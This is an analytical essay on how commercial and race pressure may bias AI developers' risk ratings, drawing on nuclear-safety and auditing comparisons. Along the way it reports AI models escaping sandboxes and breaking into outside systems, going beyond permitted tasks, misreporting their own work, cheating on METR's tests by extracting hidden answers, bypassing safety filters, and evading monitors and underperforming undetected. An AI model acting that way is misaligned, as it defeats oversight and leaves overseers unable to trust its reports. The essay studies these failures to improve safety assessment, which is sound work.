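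Shareholders may add to that pressure. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company gave them some of its financial details. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes one defence, a class of shares that keeps the founders in control. Anthropic adopted a similar structure, and its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. They can therefore ignore shareholders who want a faster release, but they also own shares, so they may want one too.

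Anthropic's managers seem to believe they are in a race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He adds that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own.

OpenAI may go public as early as 2027, and it has been releasing models quickly. On 1 September 2026 it was preparing to release its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, and planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It also lists new models on 22 September, 29 September and 26 October, but most of these were not new leading models. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol, the 29 September model, as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. Short gaps between releases also don't show how long OpenAI tested each model, because it can test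 several at once.

### How long testers get

The time outsiders get to test a model is more direct evidence of pressure, but most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models. It had given them six months for GPT-4 in 2023. An unnamed person who was testing a model at the time called the change "reckless". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do and that they were all rushing. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tests and checked versions close to the final one.

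By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond one company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. The article names several experts, including Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, but attributes the claim about days to unnamed testers. It quotes no response from developers about testing time.

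Shorter testing can make an honest result less informative. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs, and testers can complete 1,000 runs a day. Their chance of seeing the behaviour at least once would be about 26 per cent after three days and 88 per cent after three weeks. A developer that stops after three days will usually get a clean result even if nobody misreads the evidence, much as FirstEnergy's inspections found no leaks in nozzles that its workers could not see.

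Shorter tests are not always worse. Automation lets testers do more in a day, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may not need a full examination. Some testers sell evaluations, so they may have an interest in asking for more time. The comparison with GPT-4 also relies on a single model from a period when there was much less competition. A six-month test like GPT-4's would have lasted several times as long as the planned gap between GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

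Cost also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder test of hacking ability, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A developer in no hurry would face the same cost, so production pressure can't explain every weak test.

More time before release might not help with the newest risks. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can already do harm during training or internal tests. The week before the Axios article, news emerged that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups assess its systems on site, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This could give the groups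 earlier access.

### The decisions to stop in 2026

Competition does not always prevail, since several developers stopped work in 2026 that they expected to profit from. OpenAI was the first to stop on a large scale after the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to contain it.

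OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the company spent the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

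OpenAI kept selling new products while training was paused, releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The pause may still have reduced its lead over rivals, but it did not interrupt revenue the way a reactor shutdown does.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the decision just before its conference for software developers,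 which was an awkward time to cancel a release.

Anthropic and Meta also delayed work. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training in August, and the Indian Express reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes delaying the training of a powerful new model because of security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security. These are the companies' own accounts, and a company that is late for technical reasons may prefer to call the delay a precaution.

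OpenAI's three decisions all came within three months of the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to tell whether the company could have resisted the pressure if there had been no public incident. The August pause clearly followed one. The September pause followed an escape that OpenAI says it contained, but by then the company was already reviewing its models' earlier behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), that review has led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

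When a model escapes containment, the escape is evidence that containment is weaker than the company believed, and a company reasoning well should change its plans. The incident also makes it harder to continue, because regulators, customers and journalists are watching. Either could lead the company to pause, so the pause alone doesn't show whether it was responding to the evidence or protecting its reputation.

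OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer can resist pressure, because internal tests prompted it and not harm to an outsider. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a good deal of credit but objects that a private company should not decide whether a dangerous product reaches the public. The case is an imperfect test, because OpenAI could offer customers the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. A model that lies about its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to scrap it.

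The race models also allow for pauses. In the version where teams know each other's capabilities, a team that is well ahead can take more precautions without losing. An 11-day pause by a company with a strong product on sale is therefore compatible with a race. There would be stronger evidence against a race if a developer that was behind held back a model its customers wanted, before anything had gone wrong, because of a danger that fell mainly on other people.

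OpenAI returned to releasing powerful models only five weeks after training resumed. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws. OpenAI limited access to vetted security specialists, so the release is not evidence that it had abandoned caution.

### Whether developers gain by exaggerating danger

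Some critics suspect the opposite bias, that AI developers overstate risk. A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that the technology is powerful, and seeming responsible may attract customers, employees and investors. A commentary on the website The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic lost little by talking about existential risk, because the warnings set it apart from other laboratories. The commentary cites as an example Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined the company for its reputation on safety and later resigned.

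Calls for regulation can also serve a company's interests. Rai notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development in September 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues offer the explanation that a firm may want rules that bind everyone because such rules would let it spend more on safety without falling behind. On that account, a firm's warnings could be sincere and still benefit it, even if it has little public spirit.

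Anthropic's prospectus allows a partial test of the suspicion that the company overstates danger whenever it has something to sell. Of its 335 pages, 94 cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to give investors plenty of such warnings, so if Anthropic also tended to exaggerate, the prospectus should be alarming. Mowshowitz thinks it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He is very worried about AI and might find almost any company's description too mild, but the prospectus still fits poorly with the suspicion.

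The two suspicions can also both be right, because they concern different estimates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber are paying for the abilities this rating describes. OpenAI announced that model together with its successes, including the discovery of 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity.

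A developer can therefore gain from a high estimate of its model's capabilities and a low estimate of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Outsiders can check some claims about capabilities, as Mozilla did when it confirmed that the flaws were real. But a low-risk finding depends much more on claims about the remaining risk, and Mozilla's confirmation is not evidence that the safeguards will work.

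## Where could those pressures enter an AI developer's risk estimate?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low". Two months earlier, it had rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the new model had the best scores of any model so far on the company's most comprehensive test of behaviour. Anthropic had raised its risk rating in August, after incidents involving earlier models. A rating can therefore get worse while test scores improve, because people at the company decide how much each kind of evidence counts.

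### From test scores to "low"

The test, which Anthropic calls an automated behavioral audit, puts a model in simulated situations and scores behavior such as misleading users or going along with harmful requests. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports roughly 2,000 situations. Anthropic combines the audit with other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5, it also monitored the model's use inside the company, reviewed training data, studied the model's internal workings and tested whether the model could evade safeguards.

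The resulting alignment assessment is one part of a longer argument. The third of the eight claims in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
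- The training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Two lines of evidence that support "unlikely" and two that support "somewhat unlikely" combine into "very unlikely". This is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50 per cent, and each line of evidence is three times as probable from a sound model as from a misaligned one. Four independent lines then reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. But if models recognise tests and behave well in them, that one flaw could weaken several lines at once. If the four lines amount to only one, the chance falls only to 25 per cent. Anthropic lists test recognition among the argument's limitations.

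Anthropic then applies the argument to each new model. The August report mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says its overall risk assessment "remains" low, as set out in that report. A new model therefore keeps the existing rating unless somebody finds a reason to change it. This avoids repeating a long analysis for every release but puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the new model is riskier.

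Several of Anthropic's other verdicts also depend on comparing one model with another. In May, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond its most capable model. In September, it found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks, and was at or slightly above it in AI research. Small differences can accumulate. If each of five models were 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the last would be about 60 per cent riskier than the starting point, although no single comparison would look alarming. Vaughan described a similar drift at NASA. Anthropic could notice such a drift through its periodic Risk Reports, which re-examine the whole argument.

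OpenAI also relied on a comparison when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But Sol is a weak baseline, because METR (2026) had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The improvement is good news, but it doesn't establish that Astra is safe enough. Anthropic commits itself to a level of risk at this step, though in loose terms, while OpenAI reports only an improvement over its previous model.

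### How hard testers try

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers didn't give it the instructions, tools or time it needed. Elicitation is the testers' term for bringing out an ability, and developers do put effort into it. Anthropic tests versions of its models without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol.

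Testers still have to decide when they have tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asks why that model needed less strict biological filters than Fable 5 when it looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. He reports Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges how much a task requires. He objects that these weaknesses may reflect weak elicitation. If so, the test results partly depended on the testers' instructions. Anthropic could check by repeating the tests with instructions that correct both habits.

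Testers can also skip tests whose results they think they can predict. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic skipped some manual tests of that model because Mythos was already more capable. He found this understandable but would have preferred that Anthropic keep running such tests. A model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task, as the later virology result for Opus 5 suggests.

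Production pressure could also lead to the uneven checking that Ditto and Lopez studied, because testers with only a few days will probably repeat a test that gave an alarming result before one that gave a reassuring result.

### Which runs count

METR faced a choice about which runs to count when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks, from a few minutes' work to a full day's. On one of them, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

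| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 4 honestly, fails 8 and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 33 per cent if the tester leaves those runs out, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon would reach tasks of this length only under the last rule, because the other two rates are below half.

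Scoring a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without cheating. Scoring it as a success gives the same credit for finding the answer as for doing the work. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR followed its usual rule, published all three figures and called none of them robust. METR doesn't sell Sol, so the spread between the figures is evidence that evaluators have room for choice, not that METR was biased. But a developer could have published only the first figure and truthfully said it followed the usual rule. Going by Transformer's comparison, readers would have thought Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, instead of capable of nearly seven weeks' full-time work.

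Although the measurement failed, METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Developers make similar choices about ordinary product tests. In March 2026 Anthropic found nine more cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered web-research questions by unintended routes. It marked those answers wrong instead of running the test again, and the score fell from 74.72 to 74.01 per cent. The same rule would make a model look slightly safer in a test of a dangerous ability, where a lower score suggests less risk.

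### When a test can no longer rule out the danger

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models still fail it. Once they pass nearly all of it, the test is saturated. The developer can then build a harder test, assume that the model has the ability, or rely on judgement instead.

thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic reached this point in February 2026, when its tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was below the level of autonomous research ability that would require stricter ASL-4 safeguards. The company released the model based on a survey of its employees. thezvi thought the release was correct but the process was breaking down.

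There is good reason to survey employees, because they see the model fail on long, untidy projects that no standard test covers. But they work for the company that wants to release it, and in experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a flat fee favoured their own side even when a bonus rewarded accuracy. A survey also makes it harder to say in advance what result would stop a release. If most respondents think the model falls short and a few disagree, someone has to decide how many dissenters should be enough to stop it.

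In August 2026 Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated AI research at "low", but a commentary on the decision, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes Anthropic as noticeably less confident in that rating because the best task-based tests had become saturated. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied partly on the judgement that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

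That second finding depends on judgement as well as measurement. Nobody can observe how fast the same staff would have worked without AI, so the company has to estimate it. It must also decide what counts as sustained. If a company's monthly estimates of the speed-up were 1.7, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.3, the average would be 2. One analyst could report that AI had doubled the pace, and another that the speed-up had never stayed at 2 or above for two months in a row.

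Developers may also discount a saturated test when it gives an unwelcome result. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Both reasons are sensible, but the second applies equally to a low score, so Anthropic would need to be just as doubtful of a future score below the range.

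### Explaining odd behaviour

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic's assessment of the incidents adds that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection. On this account the models treated real systems as practice targets, which is alarming for security but weaker evidence of harmful aims than a knowing attack would be.

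A fourth incident fits that explanation less easily. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic left this incident out of its assessment and planned to study the transcripts separately. The explanation relies on the circumstances of the other incidents, so it would be much stronger if it also covered this one, where the circumstances were different. Meanwhile, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating and signed an agreement for METR to investigate the first three incidents.

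The rating for Opus 5 came out six days before Anthropic disclosed those three incidents. If the people who chose "very low" did not yet know about them, the later change is ordinary learning. If they did know, the important question is why the incidents affected the August rating and not the July one. The publication dates alone don't show whether they knew.

When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it also found rare cases where the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own. That is probably the best explanation for an assistant trained to finish tasks, but it only addresses motive, and an overeager model can still cause damage.

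How a developer expresses the frequency matters too. Anthropic reports that such behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. At a rate just below that limit, 100 million responses would include nearly 10,000 cases. A rate is useful for comparing models, but the total matters more if a single case could do serious harm.

### When nothing turns up

Developers often report that they looked for a problem and did not find it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1, for example, found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and no long-term strategic deception. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect these behaviours if they were present. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden fault. If a search that catches 90 per cent of such faults finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If the search catches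 only 30 per cent, the chance is still about 7 per cent.

Anthropic's own tests give a reason to doubt that the search was thorough. Of the models the company had tested, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without being detected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

OpenAI found something similar in Astra, which was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected. The number of flags could therefore have halved because monitors missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. For example, if each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and OpenAI's monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would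 halve without any improvement in behaviour.

Those figures are invented, and Astra's behaviour may well have improved. OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told the model to evade. Its alignment tests overall found fewer violations of safety and security limits, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. But OpenAI would need to know what share of each model's misbehaviour its monitors catch to tell how much of the drop in flags reflects better behaviour.

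METR had anticipated this problem in June. It found Sol's visible cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because a company that noticed and reported them would probably also notice something worse. It warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record can therefore suggest either that a model has few faults or that it hides them well, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

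According to the commentary on the August Risk Report, Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its filters' coverage and worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the report's description of a test of its monitoring system. The testers had attacked one key component, not the full system.

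### What "low" covers

Anthropic's rating categories are broad enough that risk can rise within one. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 as posing very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Near the boundary between two categories, the person choosing the rating has some freedom, because "very low, but higher" and "low" may be equally defensible.

The labels are also easy to confuse. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally described their alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. The mismatch was probably a slip, but if each label had stood for a numerical range, readers could have checked which one the evidence supported.

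In August the company chose the worse label to reflect uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That was cautious, but it also means that the written argument does not determine the rating. If managers can use their judgement to choose a worse label than the argument supports, they could also use it to choose a better one.

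After rating a model's risk, a developer still has to decide whether to release it. An earlier Anthropic Risk Report, which covers Opus 4.6, ends with a "risk-benefit determination" and has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. If the company's own success counts as a public benefit, commercial interests can enter the decision openly. Weighing benefits isn't improper, and Anthropic may be right that having a careful developer among the leading companies does some good. The danger, as at Davis-Besse, is that outsiders can't tell whether commercial interests affected the decision only after the safety question was settled.

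### Does writing a case for safety invite bias?

Regulators of railways, military aircraft and offshore oil platforms often require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's eight claims work in much the same way. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Traditional hazard analysis instead starts from the ways a system could cause harm.

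Critics often cite the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case had underestimated the danger that leaking fuel would reach a hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had been flying for decades.

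Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house, and renaming them "risk cases". Defenders of the method reply to Leveson that a good safety case includes hazard analysis, and that every approval rests on some argument, written or not. Writing the argument down gives critics specific claims to challenge. Some versions of the method also require authors to list the reasons a claim could be false and answer each one.

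Both sides have a point about Anthropic's report. All eight of its claims are reasons to think the risk is low, but because the claims are separate, outsiders can identify exactly which ones they doubt. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes or change suddenly with scale.

Listing objections may not remove the bias. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, a table that made people compare the evidence with rival explanations did not significantly change their ratings. Anthropic also has Claude review the argument. That may catch mistakes in the logic, but Claude is the family of models being assessed.

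### What would count as evidence of bias

None of these system cards, evaluations and critiques measures the bias directly. Each covers one model or one report, so it can show that a particular choice favoured release, but not that a company's choices usually do. Researchers also can't randomly assign a developer's staff to sides, the way Moore's and Murrie's teams assigned their participants.

If developers made only honest mistakes, some of their corrections after publication should make their position look better and others worse. The few examples here include both. Replacing "low" with "very low" for Mythos 5 made Anthropic's position look better. So did an edit to the Opus 4.6 system card, which narrowed the description of an earlier commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched the original commitment.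 The correction about its monitoring test made its position look worse. OpenAI (2026) also revised Astra's results on a health test after finding a misconfiguration, and updated some of its alignment tests nearly three weeks after release. These few corrections can't establish a pattern, and they leave out the mistakes nobody noticed.

Changes to thresholds are more worrying, because they can alter a verdict without a change in the evidence. Before the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic rewrote one of its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards. According to thezvi's review of that release, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons had covered models that could significantly help people trying to make them, while the new version covered only models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. He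 calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and objects that the system card described the change as a clarification although the policy called it a revision.

In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 fell below this threshold because they could not replace such experts. The company's reason is that rare expertise is what limits the development of novel weapons. thezvi disagrees because other obstacles also protect the public, and a model might help someone overcome them. The change to the threshold would be good evidence of motivated reasoning if Anthropic made it after seeing that a model was about to cross the old one. If experts had instead persuaded the company that the old wording described the danger badly, the evidence would be much weaker. The order of events and records of the internal discussion would help show which happened.

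Developers have reported some findings that went against their interests. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating even though its own argument would have let it keep the old one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's review of the August report, credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and gave it the most serious cybersecurity rating. These cases are evidence that developers do not suppress every unwelcome result.

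They are weaker evidence that developers can resist pressure, because the findings did not stop the releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the worse rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release the more powerful Model 2, but a company can keep a model private for many reasons, including cost. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence.

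Comparing developers' findings with outsiders' on the same model would be more informative. So far the published conclusions mostly agree. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 and external tests of Opus 5.5 supported its conclusions about AI research. METR also reached a reassuring conclusion in its own post on Sol. Even thezvi, who often criticises Anthropic's methods, agreed with its decision to release Opus 4.6.

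That agreement is some evidence against a large bias, but the outsiders were not fully independent. METR relied partly on OpenAI's own test scores, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. If developers can keep some disagreements from becoming public, a count of the published ones will understate how much their findings differ from outsiders'.

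## Does independent review correct a biased estimate?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, picked at random, and checked the auditors' figures against separate measurements. The random selection makes the experiment unusually good evidence about whether independence makes reviewers more truthful.

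Under the old system, a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

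The researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

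The colleges also took measurements at some plants that had kept the old arrangement. Auditors there reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, the auditors wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

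The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement, because some firms audited plants under both arrangements and reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

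Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but every auditor in the new scheme received it at the same time. The random checks probably mattered too. If each plant has a one in five chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89 per cent chance of being checked at least once.

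### Why the result may not carry over

Many of Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers, which is deliberate misstatement rather than motivated reasoning. People who know they are lying can stop when they no longer benefit from it, but people who don't notice their bias may be unable to correct it. In the company-valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents stayed biased even when they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Random assignment and central payment might still help with unconscious bias, because they give the reviewer less reason to take a side from the start.

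The colleges could also measure the correct values. But nobody can directly measure a reactor's core damage frequency, so there is no direct way to pay reviewers of an estimate for accuracy. A reviewer can still re-measure some of the inputs, for example by inspecting a pipe or repeating a test of an AI model.

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do the same job, so it was easy to assign them at random. Its regulator also acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cited about a quarter of the plants and cut off water or electricity to about a tenth. Without the threat of such penalties, honest audits might have had little effect on pollution.

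### How the regulator's review failed at Davis-Besse

The NRC was more independent than Gujarat's auditors had been. FirstEnergy could not choose a different regulator. Fees from licensees provide most of the NRC's budget, but a company can't withhold them because it dislikes a finding. The NRC still underestimated the risk at Davis-Besse, according to GAO.

Part of the problem was that the NRC's estimate was not fully independent of FirstEnergy. The NRC multiplied two probabilities, and FirstEnergy supplied one of them, the chance that a broken nozzle would lead to core damage. Any error in that figure carried through to the result. The NRC staff also relied on FirstEnergy's account of its own inspections.

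The NRC's good opinion of FirstEnergy made this worse. GAO found that, because of it, the NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, so it collected less of the information that could have changed that opinion.

More access would not have been enough, because the NRC's inspectors at the plant already knew about boric acid on the reactor lid and air monitors clogged with it. They did not realise how serious these signs could be, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised their importance.

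GAO's later review was better protected against bias. Three engineering professors, chosen partly because they had no conflict of interest, examined the NRC's calculation for GAO and found substantial problems. GAO also pointed out that even the NRC's low estimate exceeded the risk the agency generally accepts, so a reviewer could have objected to the decision without redoing the calculation. But GAO published its review in 2004, two years after workers found the cavity, and could only make recommendations. The NRC disagreed with two of the five recommendations, including one for written guidance on when to shut a plant down.

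### Advisers and peers

In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside scientists and engineers, reviewed a plan to build the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, allowed construction anyway and did not publish the committee's report.

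Congress reacted in 1957 by making the committee permanent in law and its reports on licence applications public. Fermi 1 still went ahead, and in October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. One accident doesn't prove that the committee's doubts were right. Today the NRC's commissioners appoint the committee's members, and the agency pays for its work. The committee publishes its advice, which the NRC can reject. It concentrates on licences and general safety questions, so decisions like the one to let Davis-Besse run for seven more weeks don't normally need its approval.

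The industry also reviews itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of US reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff, some borrowed from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant. The owners pay for it, and it keeps its plant reports confidential. Companies may speak more openly to such a reviewer, but the public can't tell whether they act on its findings.

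The political scientist Joseph Rees describes both the weakness and the strength of this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). For years the institute criticised how Philadelphia Electric ran its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a severe report, and the company's president and chairman soon left. The institute's criticism carried much more weight after the shutdown because the company needed to satisfy its critics to restart the plant.

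### Objections from inside

Employees often know more than any outsider, and any NRC employee can formally object by filing a "differing professional opinion", which a panel of colleagues examines. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner showed otherwise. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014, and the plant kept running.

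A rejection like that is hard to interpret. Peck may have been wrong, and an agency that uses judgement will reject some objections. But the people who decide such cases work for the agency whose decision is being disputed, so they have some reason to defend it.

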